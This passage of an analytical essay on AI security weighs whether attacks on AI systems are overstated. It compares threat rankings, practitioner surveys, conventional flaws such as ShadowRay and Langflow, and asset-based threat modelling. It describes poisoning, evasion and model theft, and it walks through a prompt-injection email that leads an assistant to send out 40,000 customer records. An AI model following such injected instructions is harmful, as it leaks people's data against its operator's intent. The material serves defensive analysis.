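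Ordinary software shows the same effect. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) used EPSS scores to estimate exploitation for whole classes of coding error. It cites a figure of 2% for individual vulnerabilities with observed exploits, but estimates that attackers exploit 43% of the classes at least 90% of the time, though not always. Ranking by class might suit AI better than ranking by numbered flaw, but this method calculates each class's figure from scores for numbered flaws, so it cannot yet produce one for prompt injection. Checking only whether anyone has used a kind of attack won't narrow the list much either, and the AI incident record has large gaps on how often each kind occurs and how much harm it does.

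As with ordinary software, defenders of AI systems can't fix everything, and most of the reasoning about why attackers reuse methods that work also applies. Ranking AI threats by observed use is therefore still reasonable in principle, but AI security lacks the data that make this approach work for ordinary software.

### A ranking for hospitals

One way around the shortage is to rank conventional attacks by observed use and then ask which of them would also work against AI systems. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) do this for hospitals in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*. They object that researchers have built threat models for clinical AI mainly from laboratory demonstrations. Using ATT&CK, they identified 44 threats known to target healthcare (25 attacker groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns). They then collected 1,214 records of the techniques these threats used, covering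 333 techniques from 2017 to 2024.

They sort the techniques into three tiers. A technique is in the top tier if at least ten of the 44 threats use it, or if at least six use it and ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources that could reveal it. A technique also qualifies if it is linked to a KEV flaw used in ransomware. Techniques used by three to nine threats are generally in the second tier, and the rest are in the third. This puts 42 techniques in the top tier and 103 in the second. The tiers reflect how widespread a technique is and how hard it is to detect, but not how often each group uses it.

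The link to AI is weaker than the ranking. MITRE publishes 33 cross-references between ATT&CK and ATLAS. Rahi and colleagues matched the remaining techniques to ATLAS themselves, by looking for attacker goals with a similar meaning. Of the 23 top-tier techniques in their main table, only 6 have a cross-reference from MITRE:

- running commands through PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool
- obtaining attack tools
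- getting a user to open a malicious file
- exploiting an application that faces the public internet
- using valid accounts
- sending phishing attachments

Rahi and colleagues inferred the other 17 mappings themselves, including the one for the most widely used technique, transferring tools onto a compromised machine, which 22 of the 44 threats use. They label these mappings clearly and call them weaker. But they write in their abstract that the top-tier techniques map "directly" to threats against clinical AI, which is too strong because most of the mappings in the table are inferred.

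MITRE's cross-references show that it considers a technique relevant to both kinds of system, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used these techniques against a hospital's AI. The study reports no case of any of the 44 threats being used against a clinical AI system, so its claim that hospitals face the same attackers on a larger attack surface is a plausible prediction rather than an observation.

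Rahi and colleagues also found that none of the reconnaissance techniques, which attackers use to study a target before breaking in, reached the top two tiers of the ranking. They attribute this gap to the few traces that reconnaissance leaves, and warn hospitals to keep watching for it anyway.

The list is still useful to a hospital. Attackers who steal a doctor's login can reach a diagnostic model as well as patient records, so monitoring for stolen accounts helps protect both. Rahi and colleagues argue that the top-tier techniques need no separate detection programme for AI, but they accept that hospitals also need controls on their models and training data. The ranking is no use for choosing those controls, because its records contain only conventional techniques. For poisoned training data and altered medical images, Rahi and colleagues cite laboratory research, even though they set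 out to replace that kind of evidence.

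## The charge of threat inflation

Rahi and colleagues, like others, complain that threat models for AI rest on laboratory attacks. Some critics go further and say that researchers have exaggerated the danger of the attacks themselves, which political scientists call threat inflation. The charge combines a claim about the evidence with a claim about people's motives, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the other.

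Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, applied the term "threat inflation" to cybersecurity. Following the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, they defined it as an attempt by elites to raise concern about a threat beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". These elites include legislators, contractors, journalists and academics. Brito and Watkins compared Washington's warnings of digital catastrophe with the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003, and asked for evidence that the public could check. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, calls their conclusions incorrect.

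Two of the faults Brito and Watkins describe could easily occur in AI security. A commission supported its warnings by citing the hundreds of thousands of times a day that outsiders probed Defense Department computers. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob, which is not evidence of a break-in. They also object to the label "weapons of mass destruction", which let officials combine the gravity of nuclear weapons with the greater likelihood of chemical and biological ones. "Attacks on AI" is a similarly broad label. An author who includes deepfake frauds in a count of such attacks, then uses the total to warn about poisoned training data, makes the same mistake.

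### What a critic has to prove

To prove threat inflation, a critic has to show that someone presented a threat as larger or more urgent than the evidence supports, and that an incentive such as sales, research funding or the rewards for publishing explains the exaggeration. A motive alone doesn't prove the charge, since a company that sells poisoning detectors may be right about poisoning. An exaggeration could also be an honest mistake.

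Suppose three people tell the security manager with the further-trained chat model to worry about poisoning. A colleague has honestly misread the 250-document experiment and thinks the researchers attacked a commercial product. A researcher gives her an early warning. He tells her that he knows of no victims, but that she should ask her supplier about its data now because the attack needs few documents and is hard to spot. His warning is reasonable even if no attack ever follows. A salesman who has read the paper properly is inflating the threat when he tells her that attackers are already doing this to companies like hers and offers her a detector.

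All three could cite the same paper, and the incident record would be the same in each case, so a lack of victims alone can't show that a warning is inflated. A critic has to compare the claim with what people knew at the time.

### The search for a real adversarial example

Critics have made the charge most often about adversarial examples, the altered inputs that attackers use for evasion. Much of the research on them relies on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the model's output. An attacker who can compute gradients can find a barely noticeable change that makes the model err. As early as 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* questioned whether the standard way of studying such attacks applied to models in actual use.

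At a research seminar in July 2022, participants from industry kept objecting that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated this claim. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from computing gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a commercial system that used deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to judge. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found that the phishers had used decades-old tricks. They have published screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

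PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces a case study from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue that appears to describe the same pages. It lists 25 company names in an altered style, 23 blurred logos, 20 cropped images and 11 stretched logos, among other tricks. The part of the detection system that compared pages by appearance missed these pages, but other parts caught them.

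The case study calls these pages adversarial examples and classes the episode as an incident. Apruzzese and colleagues use what seem to be the same pages to show that attackers don't use the methods described in research on adversarial examples. Both uses are defensible, because the term can mean any input that someone has altered to fool a model, or only one that an algorithm has optimised to do so. But a reader who sees that MITRE grades evasion as Realized could easily conclude that attackers use the academic methods, even though they may only need to blur a logo.

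The phishing data cover only the pages on which the detector was unsure. A well-optimised attack might have made the detector confidently wrong, and the experts would never have seen that page. The data also come from one company in one month. Apruzzese and colleagues knew that their evidence had limits. When they presented the paper, they answered their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

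The use of gradients may also be the wrong evidence to look for. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. This is a good reason not to base the whole charge on gradients, but it concerns what attackers could do and isn't evidence that they have done it.

Later critics have found no counterexample. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) describe a "striking absence" of documented cases in which attackers used gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. They note that a landmark 2013 paper on the subject had by then gathered more than 18,000 citations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats the point for systems that watch network traffic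 for intruders. It cites earlier work led by Apruzzese, so it adds little evidence of absence, but it explains why attackers might not bother. They can't see such a model's gradients, the systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries, and simple changes made blindly are much easier.

### What companies said they had seen

Databases contain only what somebody has reported, so other researchers asked companies directly. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations for Microsoft. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered, but they put traditional security first. One analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

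Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two said adversarial examples. The researchers suggest that people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. If so, a single well-known event influenced the answers more than a large research literature did.

These answers are better evidence of the organisations' priorities than of the threat. Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and people who don't know what an attack looks like can't say much about how common it is. Siva Kumar and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion to the critics and wanted a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably an extension of MITRE's ATT&CK. The forerunner of ATLAS appeared later that year.

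Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked a more useful question. They surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, and their descriptions break down as follows:

| What the practitioners described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attacks on the model itself | 5 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
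| Other conventional attacks, such as botnets and stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The five replies about attacks on models make up 3.6% of the sample, and some are doubtful. Three described evasion, but in two of these, self-driving vehicles had misread images, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Of the two poisoning cases, one was vague. In the other, workers hired by a partner company to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. That would be a real poisoning attack, and it required no knowledge of machine learning.

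In the survey, the researchers also asked about the most pressing security challenges before naming any attacks. They tagged 35 conventional security problems in the answers and 21 specific to attacks on machine learning. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier interview study, had found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems. So attackers were targeting these systems before chatbots became common, mostly by simple means.

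### What small surveys can miss

A survey of this size can't measure rare events. If an attack had hit one company in 500, and the 139 practitioners were a random sample from different companies, there would still be a 76% chance that none of them had encountered it. Across 50,000 companies, that rate would mean 100 victims. Even the 3.6% figure is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8%, before accounting for any bias from recruiting participants through personal contacts and online communities.

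Victims may also fail to notice an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this in a later survey of 271 practitioners, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, but the answers were spread too evenly around the middle of the scale to use.

Both Grosse surveys also predate most of today's systems. The 2022 questionnaire covered poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference and model theft, but not prompt injection. The 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. By July 2026, attackers had used jailbreaking, model copying and prompt injection in real incidents. It would now be wrong to call attacks on language models futuristic, though the description may still fit optimised adversarial examples.

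### How much access attackers really have

The 2023 survey is the best reply from this period to the charge of threat inflation. It identified the access an attacker needs for each of the six most studied attacks, then asked practitioners whether outsiders had that access to their systems.

| Attack | Access that outsiders need | Share of practitioners whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
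| Backdoor | Training data and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | The model and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 34.6% |
| Model theft | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (learning general properties of the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

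Evasion has two rows because the access it needs depends on whether the attacker can see inside the model. For every attack, at least one system allowed the access needed, but this doesn't show that anyone carried out the attacks. With 271 participants, the margin of error is around six percentage points, so the small figures are rough.

The figures also support part of the critics' case. White-box evasion, which researchers have studied heavily, was possible against the systems of about one practitioner in 25. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. Of 16 poisoning papers in a survey they cite, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which would be possible at few companies. Most published attacks for stealing a model need between 100 and 100,000 queries, whereas companies that allowed queries usually permitted either fewer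 than 100 or an unlimited number.

The objection about poisoning is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because the 250-document attack needs far less than 10% of the training data. The direct access figure also leaves out indirect routes. Many companies with closed training data had collected some of it from public sources, and 48.1% of the practitioners said they further trained somebody else's model. An attacker who poisons that model does not need access to the company's own data.

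### Reasons to overstate an attack

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the most developed explanation of why anyone would exaggerate threats, and attributes this to peer review. Reviewers expect a proposed defence to withstand attackers who know everything about it, including those using methods nobody has invented yet, but they are much more lenient with attacks. A researcher can therefore publish an attack that assumes the attacker has generous access, and later defences have to defeat it.

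Their main example is a 2023 paper about hospital staff who look up patients' records without permission and hide this from a monitoring model. The paper assumes that the attacker is a nurse or doctor with full access to that model. In the more modest version, the attacker also needs to know part of the hospital's access log, and 30% of one week's log is 24,749 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests in that week. An employee with the technical access to learn the rest could probably bypass the model.

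This is a convincing criticism of that paper. The critics call the paper representative, but it is the only attack paper they examine in detail. Their explanation also fits the definition of threat inflation poorly, because lenient reviewing can fill a field with unrealistic attacks without anyone trying to alarm the public.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning, or just under 6%. That share doesn't look excessive for such a widely used technology, but the papers' omissions are more telling. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. The winners did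 better on queries, the usual measure in research, but a criminal who pays for labour might prefer the third-placed team's attack. Even so, Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the findings of all 88 papers are significant.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that theoretical interest may have driven research priorities more than real-world risk has. They focus on the use of language models for hacking, and object to treating a model's test score as a measure of danger, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow. For example, language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing attacks fell suddenly that year, after a provider of free domain names shut down its programme. The difficulty of writing emails was therefore probably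 not what had limited phishing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from chat assistants that help hackers as only moderate, a judgement that is now out of date. The *FORGE* agents show how cheap it has become to exploit published flaws. Lukošiūtė and Swanda could fairly ask whether attackers actually use such agents, but the breach in Mexico was a real attack carried out with AI assistance.

None of these researchers traced an exaggerated claim to a company's wish to sell something. Commercial interest doesn't consistently favor one side either. Lukošiūtė and Swanda worked at Cisco, whose own framework takes the anticipatory approach.

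### Whether design can remove the risk

Other critics accept that the attacks work but deny that most companies need models that can resist them. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) begin with the drawbacks of robust models, which attackers can't reliably fool. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

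They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and training is free, the robust model is worth having only when

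z < pA

If the starting accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

z < pcA / (1 − p + pc)

When attacks cost ten times as much, the robust model is worth having even if its accuracy drops to about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The result also depends heavily on p, the frequency of attacks, which they used their own judgement to set close to zero for poisoning and white-box attacks. Because the calculation starts from the assumption that such attacks are rare, it can't be used as evidence that they are.

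Their practical advice is more persuasive than the calculation. A company can digitally sign its training data to detect tampering, make users register before they query a model, and have people check a random sample of its predictions. They argue that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the loss in the $77 million fraud against the Chinese tax system's facial recognition. Eykholt and colleagues tested a similar idea, a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50. Against a robustly trained image model, it caught a gradient-based attacker in 93 of 100 trials. An attacker could escape by sending enough innocent queries in between, but this takes longer, and the attacker has to guess how many previous queries the monitor checks.

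These measures work best when attackers have to come to the model and experiment on it. They help much less with an assistant that reads incoming mail. Registering users would not have stopped EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot. They also help less with antivirus software, because attackers can buy a copy and study it at home. Raff and colleagues accept that robust models are one of the few good options for antivirus software, and that governments, banks and successful suppliers of models should also consider them.

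Raff and colleagues also limit their claim. They explain that the 2025 version rates the attacks for an average company and doesn't assess how plausible they are against a particular target. In the 2023 version, they warn that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on models will eventually become the easiest way in, which is an argument for early warning. Their case counts against selling robust models to everyone, but not against cataloguing the attacks, since a company has to know about an attack before it can design around it.

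### Where the charge holds

The charge is strongest for optimised adversarial examples, especially white-box ones. The evidence does not support telling an ordinary company that these are an urgent threat. It is hard to accuse NIST of inflation only for listing white-box attacks in its taxonomy, since NIST states openly that they rest on a very strong assumption. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to inflation because it requires measures against adversarial examples, though only "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues (2023) call those words crucial because outsiders' access varies so much between systems.

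The charge of threat inflation holds against poisoning papers that assume the attacker can rewrite a tenth or more of the training data, but not against work in which the attacker needs only a few hundred documents. The charge is harder to judge for membership inference. More than a third of the surveyed practitioners gave outsiders the access this attack requires, and a successful attack might leave no trace, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence either way.

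Academic incentives probably encouraged research on unrealistic attacks, but even where the threat is overstated, nobody has shown that anyone deliberately tried to alarm people for money or funding. "Overstated" is therefore a fairer description of most research on adversarial examples than "inflated".

The charge of threat inflation is wrong about simple evasion, model copying and prompt injection, because real attackers have used all three. The Grosse surveys can't support extending the charge to prompt injection, because neither included questions about it.

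## Whether lists of new attacks draw attention from conventional flaws

One objection to lists of anticipated attacks is that naming exotic attacks, even accurately, takes money and attention away from more urgent work on access control, patching and the management of secrets (the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to other systems).

The claim that lists of new attacks draw attention from conventional flaws holds only if companies spend more on those attacks because a list names them, and not because a customer, a regulator or their own engineers asked for it. The extra money also has to come from conventional security rather than a larger budget. Finally, the companies have to end up less safe, which may not happen if the spending they cut did little good.

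The claim that lists of new attacks draw attention from conventional flaws is stronger than the claim that conventional flaws cause most of the present harm to AI systems, though people can easily confuse the two. The second claim could be true even if no company had ever shifted any spending because of a list.

### Attacks through ordinary weaknesses

The best-known case is ShadowRay, a campaign against servers running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work such as training across many machines. Ray's Jobs API, through which users submit work, did not check users' permissions, so anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard over the network could run commands on the machines behind it. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described attackers who had stolen scrambled passwords and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The machines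 held database logins, private keys, and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Slack.

Oligo Security dated the first sign of the campaign to 5 September 2023 because an internet address linked to one of the mining programs was already accepting connections that day. That program was installed only on 21 February 2024, so the company's claim of seven months of attacks is less certain than the attacks themselves. The scale is uncertain too. Oligo's researchers told TechTarget that they had seen about 500 exposed addresses, which could belong to hundreds of organisations. Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0*, a later report on new attacks through the same flaw, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Exposed servers are not necessarily compromised, and some of the increase may reflect Ray's popularity.

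Oligo attributes the missed flaw to a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, said the missing check was not one, because its documentation told users to run Ray only inside a protected network. Many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, and some ready-made configurations left the dashboard open. ShadowRay is therefore good evidence that an ordinary weakness can harm AI systems, but it is not good evidence that a list of AI attacks distracted anybody.

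Two more cases involve Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, versions before 1.3.0 let an attacker who had not logged in run code on the server by sending it a web request. NIST published the flaw on 7 April 2025, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May.

MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) records a different flaw in the same product. Langflow let visitors build public workflows without logging in. But it also accepted a workflow supplied by the visitor in place of the stored one, and ran any Python code in it without isolating it from the rest of the server. The 2025 repair did not prevent this because it had added a login check to another part of Langflow, and this page was meant to work without a login.

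SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the security company Sysdig caught attempts to exploit the flaw on 18 March 2026. The attempts were against honeypots, which are decoy systems, so they don't identify a victim. The flaw's CVE record became public on 20 March and CISA listed it on 25 March, so a company that waited for either would have started responding after the attacks began.

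In August 2026, CISA listed another flaw in Ray as exploited. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, explains that Ray tried to block attacks through a user's browser by checking a label that the browser sends and can change.

Hired testers also find ordinary weaknesses. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and it published its conclusions in January 2025 in the whitepaper *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. One video-processing AI application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. This could have given the attacker greater control over the system. In another case, the testers used prompt injection to trick a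 model that reads both images and text. Microsoft says that many discussions of AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities, and it advises red teams to look for both old and new weaknesses. The team chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show which kind of weakness was more common in the products.

The weaker claim is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues supports it, but with only a handful of replies, collected before chatbots became widespread. Public records probably also point to conventional flaws, but because of what gets recorded. A missing login check in Langflow gets a CVE number and a place in CISA's catalogue, while a successful prompt injection may get neither.

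### What guides to AI attacks leave out

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that grew out of a document by Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes eleven types of attack. It assumes that ordinary protections, such as those against unauthorised network access, are already in place, and it excludes attacks on standard vulnerabilities unless they interfere with the AI's own processes. Mining cryptocurrency on somebody else's Ray server would be outside its scope. The guide does cover Rowhammer, which corrupts data by disturbing a computer's memory chips, although the attacker needs access to the physical memory. A reader who mistook the guide for a complete list could prepare for Rowhammer but leave a dashboard open to the internet.

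The usual reply is that AI-specific lists supplement general ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues state their assumption openly, NIST's taxonomy also leaves conventional attacks to other documents, and OWASP has a separate Top 10 for web applications. A guide that repeated all of ordinary security would make the attacks its readers don't know harder to find. General catalogues also cover AI products. The MITRE ATT&CK (2024) entry on ShadowRay lists the break-in under a familiar technique, exploiting an application that faces the public internet.

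This reply works only if someone in the company reads both lists. Oligo discussed Ray with industry experts who had not heard of its Jobs API or of the flaw, and warns that AI experts are not security experts. Where data scientists run their own servers and no security team reviews them, ordinary protections may be missing. Authors could reduce the danger with little effort by stating at the top of the list which protections they assume, so that readers can check those first.

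A list can also name the right threat but recommend the wrong remedy. Rich Harang (2025) makes this criticism in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, which discusses an edition that OWASP has since replaced. Harang works on language model security and had contributed to the edition before it. His main complaint about the poisoning entry is that it recommends tracking versions of the training data but omits access control, which he considers the most important defence. Without access control, someone could contaminate a dataset again after it has been cleaned.

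Harang wants OWASP to keep the new threats on its list. He calls prompt injection "in many ways the fundamental vulnerability of LLM applications" and agrees that it belongs at the top. But he would rename the entry on excessive agency (models with too much power to act) to "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the old rule that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. He also thinks that keeping security controls outside the model should be the first remedy for leaked system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model), where OWASP lists it fourth. He still calls the list's existence "a net good".

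Harang's criticism suggests a more modest version of the original objection. A security team might spend its money on the right threat and still neglect access control, because the list presents poisoning as a new problem and directs the team towards new tools. OWASP could fix this by rewriting the remedies, without removing or demoting any entries.

### Evidence of displaced budgets

The closest thing to direct evidence is a survey of nearly 3,200 people in 20 countries, which S&P Global's 451 Research carried out for the security company Thales. Thales (2025) announced the results with two versions of the main finding. In the headline points, 52% of respondents report that AI security spending is displacing traditional security budgets, while in the text below, 52% are putting AI security ahead of other security needs. THE Journal's *AI Security Spend Surges While Traditional Security Budgets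 Shrink* (2025) quotes a third version from the full report, in which the spending is "eating into existing security budgets".

These versions make different claims, because a company can put AI security first without necessarily spending less on access control. It can use new money, or draw on an existing security budget that is growing. THE Journal's headline goes further, but the survey figures it reports don't show that traditional budgets shrank. Only about two-thirds of the respondents' organisations used multifactor authentication for their cloud systems. That is a worrying gap in ordinary security, but to blame it on AI spending, a critic would need to know whether the share would have been higher without that spending.

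A later survey by Thales (2026) found that the share of organisations with a dedicated AI security budget had risen from 20%, but 53% still paid for AI security out of existing security budgets. In its results for defence organisations, Thales puts the latter figure at 47% and adds that the research was observational and "makes no causal claims". Thales sells security products, including the encryption that it says companies neglect, so it has an interest in the finding.

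Other figures make it less likely that AI threats have drawn much money away from conventional security. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* covers a benchmark from RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share threat information. In 2025, average security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, the extra $1.8 million could have paid for new AI controls without cuts elsewhere. More than half of the respondents expected another increase in 2026, usually of 10% or less. In March 2026 the consultancy BCG found that most organisations had adopted only minimal AI-specific security controls, although just 70 respondents answered that question. Organisations with so few of these controls can't have diverted much money to them, but their staff may still have spent time on AI threats.

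None of these surveys links the spending to a list. A company that adopts AI agents has to secure them whether or not OWASP publishes anything, so some spending would shift anyway. The older interviews for Microsoft point slightly the other way, since organisations put traditional security first in 2020 despite years of publicity for adversarial examples. The causal claim is a reasonable suspicion, but it has no direct evidence yet.

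Researchers could test whether lists of new AI attacks draw attention from conventional flaws by running an experiment. They would describe a company with unpatched servers and a chat model to several hundred security managers, and ask them to divide a fixed security budget. Some managers, chosen at random, would get only a general list of threats, and others would get an AI list as well. If the second group spent less on access control and patching, the AI list would be the cause. A third group could get the AI list with MITRE's evidence grades, to see whether managers who have the grades spend more on ordinary security than the second group. The study's weakness is that people may spend an imaginary budget differently from a real one.

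A field study would have to separate the effect of a list from the effect of using AI at all. Suppose that companies which adopt an AI list take 30 days to install a typical patch beforehand and 38 days afterwards. Similar companies launch similar AI products over the same period without adopting the list, and their time rises from 30 days to 36. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is a standard one:

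effect of the list = (38 − 30) − (36 − 30) = 2 days

A critic who looked only at the adopters would blame the list for all eight days. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the list. Even a reliable result of two days would have to be weighed against any attacks on the model that the list had helped prevent.

### When new and old flaws combine

All this treats the two kinds of flaw as rivals for the same budget, but attackers can use both in one attack. Suppose the security manager's company has an assistant that reads customers' emails and answers them. To look up orders, the assistant calls a database tool. The developer who built the tool gave it an administrator's login to save time, so it can read all 40,000 customer records. The assistant can also send email to any address. An attack might go like this:

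1. The attacker writes to customer service about a late parcel and hides an instruction in the email to look up every customer and send the results to an outside address.
2. The assistant reads the email and follows the instruction.
3. The database tool returns all 40,000 records, because its login permits this.
4. The assistant sends the records to the attacker.

The attack combines a new kind of flaw, the injected text, with a very old one, the administrator's login. The attacker needs the injection to reach the database tool, but would gain very little from the injection without the login.

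The manager would probably be disappointed if she spent her money only on a filter that recognises injected instructions. If the filter catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 differently worded emails has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 99.5%, of getting at least one through. A real filter might improve after failed attempts, but the attacker might also learn from them.

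Least privilege limits what an attacker can get from a successful injection. The company could restrict the tool to the record of the customer whose email the assistant is answering, and let the assistant reply only to the address on that record. Code outside the model would have to enforce both limits, because an injected instruction could override a rule in the model's prompt. An attacker whose injection worked would then receive only his own record. If he forged another customer's address, the reply would go to that customer.

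The example supports including conventional controls in AI lists. It does less to support dismissing the worry that lists of new attacks draw attention from conventional flaws, because a company that postponed work on access control to add the filter would have made a bad trade.

Least privilege also has limits. Some assistants need broad access to be useful. EchoLeak exploited access that Microsoft 365 Copilot was meant to have, and narrowing that access would have reduced the possible leak but made Copilot less useful. Least privilege does little against evasion or membership inference, which may require only an ordinary user's access. It also doesn't keep out 250 poisoned web pages that a developer's own software collects. Harang's access control would stop someone from tampering with a stored dataset, but the developer would still have to check where the data came from.

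### Starting from what the attacker could change

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, avoid having to choose between old and new flaws. They work at Intel and propose that defenders begin with the assets, the parts of an AI system that an attacker would want to read, change or block. They identify eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
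- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for validating or monitoring a model
- the results of that validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings that control a model's design and training

A defender using a catalogue such as ATLAS usually takes one attack, goes through the whole system to see whether someone could carry it out, and then does the same for the next attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead have the defender go through the product once and record what each vulnerability, conventional or not, would let an attacker do to each asset. The defender can then compare any number of attacks with that record.

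The record replaces the traditional trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability with nine capabilities. Four are ways of reading an asset, from seeing all of it to observing how often the system uses it. Another four are ways of writing to it, and the ninth is withholding it. The most useful one for AI is "contribute", which means adding material to an asset without being able to read the rest. For example, a stranger who hides instructions in a tool's description contributes to the model's input without seeing the user's request, and one whose web page enters a training set contributes to the dataset.

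Capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to the next. An attacker who can change a training dataset at will can influence the resulting model but can't set its parameters directly. Applied to some of the cases above, the method gives the following results:

| Weakness | Usual label | What the attacker gains | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Ray server that holds training data accepts jobs from anyone | Conventional | Arbitrary changes to the dataset, and so influence over the model | Authentication and a closed network |
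| A training set includes public web pages | AI-specific | A contribution to the dataset, and so influence over the model | Checks on where the data came from |
| A model reads the descriptions of outside tools | AI-specific | A contribution to the model's input, and so influence over its output | Approval of tools and limits on the model's actions |

The open Ray server and the public web pages would appear in different catalogues, but an attacker could use either to poison a model. The open server is a conventional weakness, and it gives the attacker more power over the data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also note that training normally only needs to read a dataset. A company can therefore deny the training software permission to change the stored copy, so that an attacker who breaks into that software can't permanently alter the data through it.

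Defenders who use the method still need lists of attacks. A defender who has recorded that strangers can contribute to the dataset must learn from another source that 250 documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard existing frameworks as complementary to their own. They illustrate the method on an enterprise system that retrieves documents for a language model, but one example isn't enough to establish whether teams that use it find more flaws or spend their money better.

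It also doesn't cover how often attackers use each route. The security manager could learn from it that a stolen employee login and a careless contractor would both let someone alter her customer conversations, but not which is more likely. In this case she may not need to know, because her one spare engineer could reduce both risks by restricting who can change the stored conversations.

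## The case for listing attacks before they are used

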